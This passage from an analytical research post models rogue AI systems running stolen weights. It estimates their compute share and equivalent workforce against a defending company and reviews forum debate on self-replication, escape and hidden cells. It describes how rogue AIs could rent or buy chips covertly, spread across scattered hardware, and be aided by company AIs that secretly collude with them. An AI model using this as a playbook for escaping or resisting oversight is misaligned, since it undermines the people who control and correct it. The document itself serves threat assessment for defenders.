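The other substitute is to use more tokens on each task. In 2023 Villalobos and Atkinson of Epoch AI estimated that making up for a tenfold cut in training compute takes 10 to 100 times as much inference compute. Trades in the opposite direction save inference compute but require training compute. For example, Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* describes training a smaller model on more data so that each token takes less compute.

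Later estimates are similar. In Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, Ord writes that ten times as much inference often improves performance as much as three to ten times as much training. On GPQA-diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Ruiloba Portilla found that models trained with about 10²⁴ operations needed 1.6 million tokens to match the score that models trained with 10²⁵ reached with 111,300. He puts the extra inference needed at 1.4 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 25, but his token counts give a factor of 14.

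Each of these factors reduces the number of workers proportionally. The table starts with 1 million tokens a second in total and 94 tokens a second per worker, and shows how many workers remain if the rogue system tries to match a model trained with ten times as much compute.

| Estimate of the trade | Tokens per task multiplied by | Workers left |
|---|---|---|
| No trade | 1 | 10,600 |
| Lowest estimate (Ord; Villalobos and Atkinson) | 10 | 1,060 |
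| Ruiloba Portilla's token counts | 14 | 740 |
| Ruiloba Portilla's stated factor | 25 | 420 |
| Highest estimate (Ord; Villalobos and Atkinson) | 100 | 106 |

The loss may be smaller relative to an opponent's workforce. Under Davidson's square-root rule, which newer models haven't followed, a model with ten times the training compute takes about three times as much compute per token, so an opponent running such a model would need more compute for each worker.

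Longer thinking also slows each copy down. If the extra tokens form one chain of reasoning, a copy that uses 14 times as many tokens takes 14 times as long to finish. Running several attempts in parallel avoids the delay but helps mainly when the system can tell which attempt succeeded.

The trade also has a limit. In every period that Ruiloba Portilla examined, scores stopped rising beyond some number of tokens, and models with more training compute scored higher at any token budget. Epoch AI likewise says that the trade often works only over a few orders of magnitude. A rogue system that was a little behind could make up the difference on some tasks by thinking longer, but it would then have a much smaller workforce. However many tokens it used, it would fall behind opponents who continued to train new models.

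### The Rogue Replication Timeline

*Rogue Replication Timeline* is a fictional scenario that branches off from AI 2027 in mid-2026. In it, a company releases the weights of a model that can copy itself across cloud computers, and rogue copies multiply faster than governments can remove them. There are about 100,000 rogue instances in November 2026, of which 70% are trying to earn money, 20% take part in cyberwarfare and 3% have destructive goals. In early 2027 there are about 1 million.

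The rogue AIs in the scenario face the limits described above. They can improve themselves only by fine-tuning and better scaffolding (the software that gives a model tools and instructions). They stay well behind the leading companies' models and catch up only when the weights of Agent-2, a much stronger model, leak in 2027. In a comment on the post, the scenario's author says that Agent-2 is too large for the rogue population to exceed a few million instances.

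That limit is plausible if Agent-2 is the 10-trillion-parameter model that Dean forecasts for early 2027 in the same AI 2027 scenario. At 352 copies per rack, 1 million instances would need about 2,800 full racks, or 520,000 H100e. That is 1.1% to 1.6% of the 32 to 48 million H100e that Epoch AI's growth rates imply for the end of 2026. Three million instances would need 3% to 5%.

The number of instances also differs from the number of workers they equal. At 12 tokens a second each, 1 million instances of Agent-2 would match about 125,000 people working at the same moment. The 100,000 instances of November 2026 run a smaller model, and they would fit on about 35 racks if that model resembled Kimi K2.6.

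In October 2026, Sourbut wrote in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* that AI systems had broken into other organisations' computers and broken out of their own restrictions, but that a full escape was still hypothetical. So the publicly known number of escaped instances was zero a month before the scenario has 100,000. ABC News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (2026) describes agents that reached the internet over the summer and, in at least one case, coordinated with one another there. Perrigo (2026), in *How Rogue AI Could Act Like an Invasive Species*, wrote that an attack by OpenAI agents on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, suggested an escape "could be on the horizon".

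*What if Agent-4 breaks out?*, a companion post by the scenario's author, also describes the rogue AIs of mid-2026 as too weak to be a major concern.

An agent that breaks into another company's computers while still running on its developer's chips has no inference compute of its own, so the developer can end the attack by stopping the model. A system running stolen weights on other chips would continue after the developer did this, as long as at least one group of those chips had enough memory to hold the model.

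## What a compute share is worth in a conflict

Suppose a rogue system with stolen weights holds 1% of the world's AI chips, and the company that built the model holds 15%. The company has 15 times the compute, but it would have 15 times as many AI workers on the conflict only if it used its chips the way the rogue system does. Normally it uses most of them for training, experiments and serving customers.

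### The ratio as a product

The number of workers that one side has on the conflict is proportional to a product of four quantities:

workers ∝ C × f × u × e

- C is the side's compute, in H100e.
- f is the fraction of that compute running AI workers on tasks relevant to the conflict.
- u is utilisation.
- e is the work done per token, divided by the compute each token takes.

With D for the defender and R for the rogue system, the ratio of the two workforces is:

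W_D ÷ W_R = (C_D ÷ C_R) × (f_D ÷ f_R) × (u_D ÷ u_R) × (e_D ÷ e_R)

If both sides run the same model on the same kind of work, e is the same for both and the last factor is 1. The comparison then doesn't depend on the two guesses about the model in Denain and colleagues' estimate of 7 million workers, which are the operations GPT-5 needs per token (a sixfold range) and the tokens that match a human workday (a 33-fold range). It doesn't depend on the size of the world's compute stock either, because 15% against 1% is 15 to 1 whether 12 million or 16 million H100e are running.

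Utilisation doesn't cancel in the ratio of the two sides' workers, because each side has its own. If the stated ranges for OpenAI were independent 90% intervals, the top of the interval would be about 80 times the bottom for a count of workers, but about 14 times the bottom for the ratio between two such fleets. A rogue system would hide its chips, which would widen the interval for the ratio, but the ratio is still much better known than either count.

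The conversion rate cancels only if it is the same for both sides. Davidson's GPT-4 estimate implies 300 eight-hour workers per H100e, and Epoch AI's GPT-5 estimate implies 15. Using the first rate for the rogue system and the second for the defender would give the rogue system a spurious 20-fold advantage. The kind of work also has to match, because a company answering short customer questions gets many more tokens from a chip than a rogue system running long hacking sessions, even if both run the same model.

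### AI 2027's company against a 1% share

For the first quarter of 2027, Dean forecasts that the leading AI company will use about 7 million H100e, roughly 15% of the world's total. A 1% share of the world's total would be about 470,000 H100e. He calls his forecast of how the company divides its compute a best guess. The last column below shows the ratio of defender to rogue workers if the company assigns the compute in that row and all the rows above it to the conflict, and both sides have the same model and utilisation.

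| Use of the company's compute | Share of its compute | Defender workers per rogue worker |
|---|---|---|
| Research AIs | 6% | 0.9 |
| Serving customers | 20% | 3.9 |
| Generating training data | 27% | 8 |
| Experiments | 14% | 10 |
| Training runs | 30% | 14.6 |
| Monitoring its own AIs | 3% | 15 |

The research AIs use 6% of 15%, or 0.9% of the world's compute, which is slightly less than the rogue system has. Adding the customers' chips brings the total to 26% of 15%, or 3.9%.

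Even the 0.9 overstates the company's position on the first day, since its research AIs would be busy designing the next model. The fraction of compute on relevant work is close to zero until somebody notices the rogue system and gives the research AIs new instructions.

The ratio of 15 to 1 is also slightly too high. Dean's rule of thumb is that a model using a tenth as much compute per token checks half of all the tokens the main models handle, so monitoring takes about a twentieth as much compute as the work it covers. A company that turned its whole fleet into AI workers would need nearly 5% of its chips for monitoring, which lowers the ratio to about 14 to 1. A company that has just lost control of one model has good reason not to cut back on monitoring the others.

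Dean projects that by the end of 2027 the leading company will have 20% of the world's compute, and will use 6% of that for research AIs and 13% for customers. Its advantage over a 1% share then becomes 1.2 to 1 counting only the compute for research AIs, 3.8 to 1 with the customer compute added, and 20 to 1 counting all its compute. The ratios at the low end change little because most of the company's new compute goes to experiments.

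Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, said in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028* (2026) that the leading companies use 50% of their compute for research, 10% for developing the models they release, and 40% for inference. With that split, a company with 15% of world compute would have 6 to 1 from its inference chips alone. Patel expects the inference share to fall, because he thinks companies gain more from research than from selling tokens. He also expects most compute to be used for running models as part of training them, so those chips would already be doing something close to inference.

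### How quickly the company could move its chips

The chips that serve customers or generate training data already have a model loaded, so the company can redirect them by refusing incoming requests and giving the copies other work. Chips used for experiments and training runs have to load the weights first. Over a link that carries 10 gigabytes a second, 5 terabytes of weights arrive in about eight minutes, so the transfer wouldn't hold the company up.

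Halting a flagship training run can free only a small share of a company's chips. Patel said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that Anthropic's initial training of its Mythos model used less than 200 megawatts for about two months, while the company had gigawatts of capacity. Research experiments used far more of that capacity. Patel also mentioned that OpenAI had announced a two-week halt to training, so companies can stop such work when they think they must.

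Deciding to cut off customers would probably take longer than the engineering. Patel says that Anthropic's revenue has reached as much as $50 million a year per megawatt. Dean's company would serve its customers with about 1.4 million H100e, which draw between 1,200 and 1,500 megawatts. At Patel's figure, turning them away would cost $160 million to $200 million a day in revenue. A board that wasn't sure the threat was real would hesitate to give up that much. Some of the customers would be banks, power companies and security firms using the model to protect their own networks, so cutting them off could help the rogue system.

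The company doesn't control every chip that runs its models, either. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI has no operational control over the chips Microsoft uses to serve OpenAI models to its own customers. OpenAI would need Microsoft's agreement to redirect those chips.

Neither side could add many chips quickly. According to Patel, customers contract for most compute well before anyone builds it. SpaceX and Meta are exceptions, since they build data centres without a tenant and can rent them out at short notice. Installing chips also takes time. After chips arrived, the cloud company CoreWeave needed about three months to install them in early 2025 and had cut that to weeks by the end of the year, according to Epoch AI.

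The company can quickly make up the work it misses by responding slowly. If a 1% share does one unit of work a day, the rogue system does 30 units during a 30-day delay. If none of the company's AIs worked on the conflict in that time, the company would be 30 units behind. After redirecting everything to the conflict, it would do 15 units a day to the rogue system's one, and would catch up in just over two days. The delay matters if the rogue system can do something in those 30 days that the company can't undo, such as copying itself to places nobody knows about.

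### Changing the assumptions

Because the four factors multiply, we can work out the effect of each change to the example separately. The table starts with the same company and 1% share.

| Change | Research AIs only | With customers' chips | With all chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 | 3.9 | 15 |
| Defender's model does 3.6 times the work per chip | 3.2 | 14 | 54 |
| Rogue system gets a fifth of the output per chip | 4.5 | 20 | 75 |
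| Rogue system spends 70% of its labour earning money | 3 | 13 | 50 |
| Defender's research AIs run on specialised chips | 1.8 | 4.8 | 16 |
| Five developers act together | 2.8 | 12 | 47 |

**A better model.** Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, or 3.6-fold in six months. The table uses 3.6 as the advantage of a defender whose model is six months ahead of the stolen one. This is probably too large, because part of the fall comes from cheaper hardware that the rogue system could also use.

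The stolen model could also be better than the one serving customers. Patel said that OpenAI had not yet widely deployed its newest model, Astra, even inside the company. If a thief took a model like that and it did twice as much work per chip as the one serving customers, the 3.9 would drop to 2.4 until the company loaded the better model everywhere.

**Poor utilisation.** A rogue system that has to take chips where it finds them will often have groups barely large enough to hold the model's weights. In the extreme case from the previous section, the smallest working group of B200s produced about a nineteenth as much output per chip as a full rack. The table's figure of one fifth is a milder guess. The defender's chips would stop sitting idle once the company gave them a long queue of internal work.

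The rogue system's own fraction f is unlikely to be 100%, because some of its labour has to go to paying for chips, replacing copies that people shut down and hiding its traffic. In the scenario *Rogue Replication Timeline*, 70% of the rogue instances are trying to earn money in November 2026. That would leave only 30% for the conflict, and the company's research AIs alone would outnumber them three to one.

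**Specialised chips.** In Dean's forecast, the research AIs run mostly on chips built for inference, which read memory about twice as fast per H100e as ordinary chips. Dean's company runs 300,000 copies at 230 tokens a second, a total of 69 million tokens a second. The rogue system's 470,000 H100e would fill about 2,600 ordinary Blackwell racks, which at rated speed could run 900,000 copies of the same model at 42 tokens a second, a total of 38 million. The ratio between the totals is again 1.8. The company's copies would also think more than five times as fast. If λ is 0.5, so that extra parallel workers add relatively little, the company would make about three times as much progress with its 6% as the rogue system would with all its compute.

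In the table, the five leading developers hold 47% of the world's running compute, their share at the end of 2025 if buyers took two quarters to install chips. To defend together, these rival companies would have to tell each other how the attack worked, and some might prefer to protect only their own systems. Their combined share is likely to grow. Epoch AI calculates that if the top two developers quadruple their compute every year while the world's stock triples, those two developers' share doubles in two and a half years. If a rogue system stayed at 470,000 H100e while the world's stock tripled in a year, its share would fall from 1% to a third of 1%.

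**Human approval.** Most of these changes help the defender, but requiring people to approve what the AIs do could cancel all of them. Dean's company has 420,000 H100e running research AIs, which at Epoch AI's rate for GPT-5 match about 2.1 million people working at once. Suppose each AI worker needs one decision from a person per hour of work, and the company has 1,000 reviewers who can each make 20 decisions an hour. The reviewers can keep 20,000 AI workers busy, less than 1% of the total. Redirecting the customers' chips would add nothing, because the extra workers would also be waiting for approval.

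To use all 2.1 million AI workers, the company would have to let each of them work for about 100 hours per decision. It could approve whole classes of action in advance, such as patching its own servers, and review individually only actions like entering another organisation's network. A rogue system would not have to wait for such approvals.

### Goals with a fixed price and goals that depend on outnumbering

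A ratio is useful when each side's success depends on how much the other side does, as when a rogue system tries to build better AI faster than the developers or to keep copies running while defenders hunt for them. Other goals, such as writing a particular program, take a roughly fixed amount of labour regardless of the size of the opposing workforce. For those goals, the relevant figure is the rogue system's own number of workers, which carries all the uncertainty that cancelled out of the ratio.

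If 16 million H100e were running worldwide at the end of 2025, a share of only 0.1% would be 16,000 H100e, or about 88 Blackwell racks. The estimate by Denain and colleagues implies 14.6 eight-hour workers per H100e, so those chips would match about 230,000 workers. Scaling the estimate's 90% interval to this share gives a range of roughly 13,000 to 10 million workers.

Suppose a goal needs 10,000 worker-years, about a year's work by everyone employed at the companies that build the most advanced models. The table shows how long the AI workers running on a 0.1% compute share would take if the work could be divided perfectly among them.

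| Workers from 16,000 H100e | Time for 10,000 worker-years |
|---|---|
| 13,000 | 9 months |
| 230,000 | 16 days |
| 10 million | 9 hours |

The method reaches its limit in the last row, because almost no task on that scale can be split into parts that copies can all do at the same time. The first row may be the most instructive, because even its pessimistic figure amounts to a large organisation that would finish within a year.

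The low end deserves more weight than a 90% interval suggests. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dwarkesh Patel supposed that a gigawatt could sustain roughly a million white-collar workers, which comes to about 17,000 for a 0.1% share. A 0.1% share running Dean's 10-trillion-parameter model would match about 12,000 workers. Epoch AI's estimate, which doesn't depend on the token price, is that the memory shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents on frontier models at once, so 0.1% of that larger stock could run 33,000 to 171,000 agents. A 0.1% share also grows as the total stock grows. If 32 to 48 million H100e are running at the end of 2026, 0.1% is 32,000 to 48,000 H100e, and the central estimate doubles or triples.

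None of these numbers helps with a step that the model always fails.

Some goals look fixed but depend on the opponent. Suppose a rogue system wants to break into a network, and both sides are searching the network's software for security flaws. Assume that a flaw is more likely to go to the side with more workers, in proportion to their numbers, and that the defender fixes each flaw it finds first. If the defender has R workers for each rogue worker, the rogue system finds a given flaw first with probability 1 ÷ (1 + R). If there are K flaws and any one of them is enough, its chance of getting in is:

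1 − (R ÷ (1 + R))^K

| Defender workers per rogue worker | 1 flaw | 10 flaws | 100 flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 53% | over 99% | nearly 100% |
| 3.9 | 20% | 90% | nearly 100% |
| 15 | 6% | 48% | over 99% |
| 47 | 2% | 19% | 88% |

With one flaw, moving from 0.9 to 15 makes the defender fairly safe. With 100 flaws, even five developers working together would probably lose the race for at least one of them. The defender can improve these odds without more chips by searching its software before the conflict starts, when the rogue system has no workers, and by arranging the network so that an attacker needs more than one flaw. The formula also ignores the time it takes to install a fix, and that delay favours the attacker.

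A plan can begin with steps that take a fixed amount of work, such as earning the first million dollars or taking over a few hundred machines, and end with steps that depend on how strong the opposition is. The 15 to 1 ratio begins to matter when the owners notice and the AI has to hold on to those machines against them.

### Whether a small share is enough

In May 2024, Segerie warned in *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation* that AI systems able to copy themselves and evade shutdown might soon be impossible to remove. Richard Ngo, then at OpenAI, disagreed in the comments. He thought such systems would have to operate at the edges of society and constantly fight off attempts to shut them down. To stay relevant, they would also need to improve themselves as fast as the leading companies, with far less compute. He considered the threat overrated for AI of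 roughly human ability, but not for superintelligent systems.

Ngo's argument is about a relative goal. It is strong if the rogue system has to keep up in AI research, because the system has no training chips to spare and its model falls further behind each month. It applies much less to a plan that needs a fixed amount of compute and that the stolen model can already carry out.

Ryan Greenblatt, who later wrote the "slow corporations" thought experiment with Eli Lifland, agreed that the compute gap was probably a problem for rogue systems. But he worried that if developers slowed down because their own models looked dangerous, rogue systems could keep going and catch up. Ngo replied that a world able to agree on a pause could also agree to suppress rogue systems. Greenblatt thought this likely, at perhaps 60%, but not likely enough to feel safe. He guessed that powerful rogue AI systems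 might make a serious attempt to slow down 20% less likely to work.

In Dean's forecast, training runs, experiments and training data take up 71% of the company's compute. A pause would free those chips, and the company could raise its ratio from 3.9 to nearly 15 while its model stopped improving. A pause therefore reduces the defender's lead in model quality but lets it run more AI workers, provided the pause agreement allows it to use the chips that way. If the agreement required the chips to stay unused, Greenblatt's worry would hold in full.

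The two also differed over whether a rogue system could get chips at all. Ngo argued that more labour makes a rogue system easier to detect, and that governments would find it fairly easy to stop it paying for compute, but not to stop the crimes it commits to raise the money. Even a 0.1% share, or 16,000 H100e, costs $500,000 to $800,000 a day to rent at $1.30 to $2.10 an hour each, so a rogue system renting that much in one place would be a conspicuous customer.

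Hjalmar Wijk, a researcher at METR, replied that chips were scattered around the world and that many sellers hardly checked who was buying. A rogue system could recruit people to buy hardware in shops or set up fake startups. If it worked as dozens or hundreds of separate cells, finding one wouldn't reveal the rest, and governments have rarely eliminated insurgent groups or hacker networks organised that way. Another commenter said they had rented 24 H100s the week before without any identity check. A rogue system would need about 670 rentals of that size to reach a 0.1% compute share.

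Wijk thought that the world could shut rogue systems out of most of the chip supply but that eliminating them entirely would be hard. He did not argue that they would hold 5% of all chips or compete with a well-funded company. So he and Ngo both expected the share to be small. They were mostly answering different questions, since Ngo was asking whether rogue systems could compete and Wijk was asking whether anyone could get rid of them.

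Wijk also estimated how well scattered chips would work, using a hypothetical model with 10 terabytes of weights, a quarter of them active for each token. The model would be spread over 20 machines, each with eight H100s, joined by ordinary links of one gigabyte a second. The links could carry enough data for about 15,000 tokens a second, which would keep the chips at 20% to 25% of capacity. That is as high as the utilization Epoch AI assumes for OpenAI.

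Wijk's rough estimate, which he called borderline, leaves out the KV caches. The 160 chips hold 12.8 terabytes, so about 2.8 terabytes remain after the weights, enough for 110 copies with the 25-gigabyte caches that Dean assumes. Each token passes through all 20 machines in turn, and each machine needs over four milliseconds to read its part of the active weights. Without speculative decoding, a copy can therefore write at most about 12 tokens a second, and all the copies together about 1,300, less than a tenth of Wijk's figure. Storing the weights at half a byte each would raise the total to perhaps a third of his figure. Scattered chips would work, but a 1% share of compute made up of them might be worth only a fraction of a 1% share in a defender's data centre.

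Another commenter suggested that rogue systems might end up with more compute than the developers by stealing it, since a good enough hacker could take over 90% of the internet. But most computers on the internet can't run a large model at a useful speed, and five companies own about 70% of the world's AI compute. To get a majority of AI chips, a rogue system would have to take over several of the best-defended networks in the world and keep control of them while their owners could still switch off the power.

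Segerie answered Ngo that people might not react, since most AI is useful and rules against rogue systems would also burden everyone else. He expected open-source developers to keep finding better ways to shrink models and run them on scattered hardware, so a rogue system wouldn't have to make every improvement itself. When Ngo objected to his strongest wording, Segerie agreed that it was a bit too much, but he still thought it fair to speak of a point of no return, because self-copying systems might be very hard to stop. Ngo compared rogue systems to North Korea's weapons programme in a race between the United States and China. He wrote that they could be a problem in some possible worlds, but always a much smaller one than the race, and that governments with the will to solve the main problem could easily solve this one too.

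Ngo thought the bigger problem was the millions of AI systems that people deploy on purpose, including on sensitive work such as improving AI. Some of these systems may have goals their developers didn't intend. This also affects the ratio, because the company's AI workers may be copies of the model that went rogue. If 10% of them secretly worked for the other side, the company's 15 would become 13.5 and the rogue system's 1 would become 2.5, for a ratio of 5.4 to 1. If about 47% did, the two sides would be equal. Redirecting every chip to AI workers would then give the company no advantage, and it would have given the rogue system's allies access to the company's defences.
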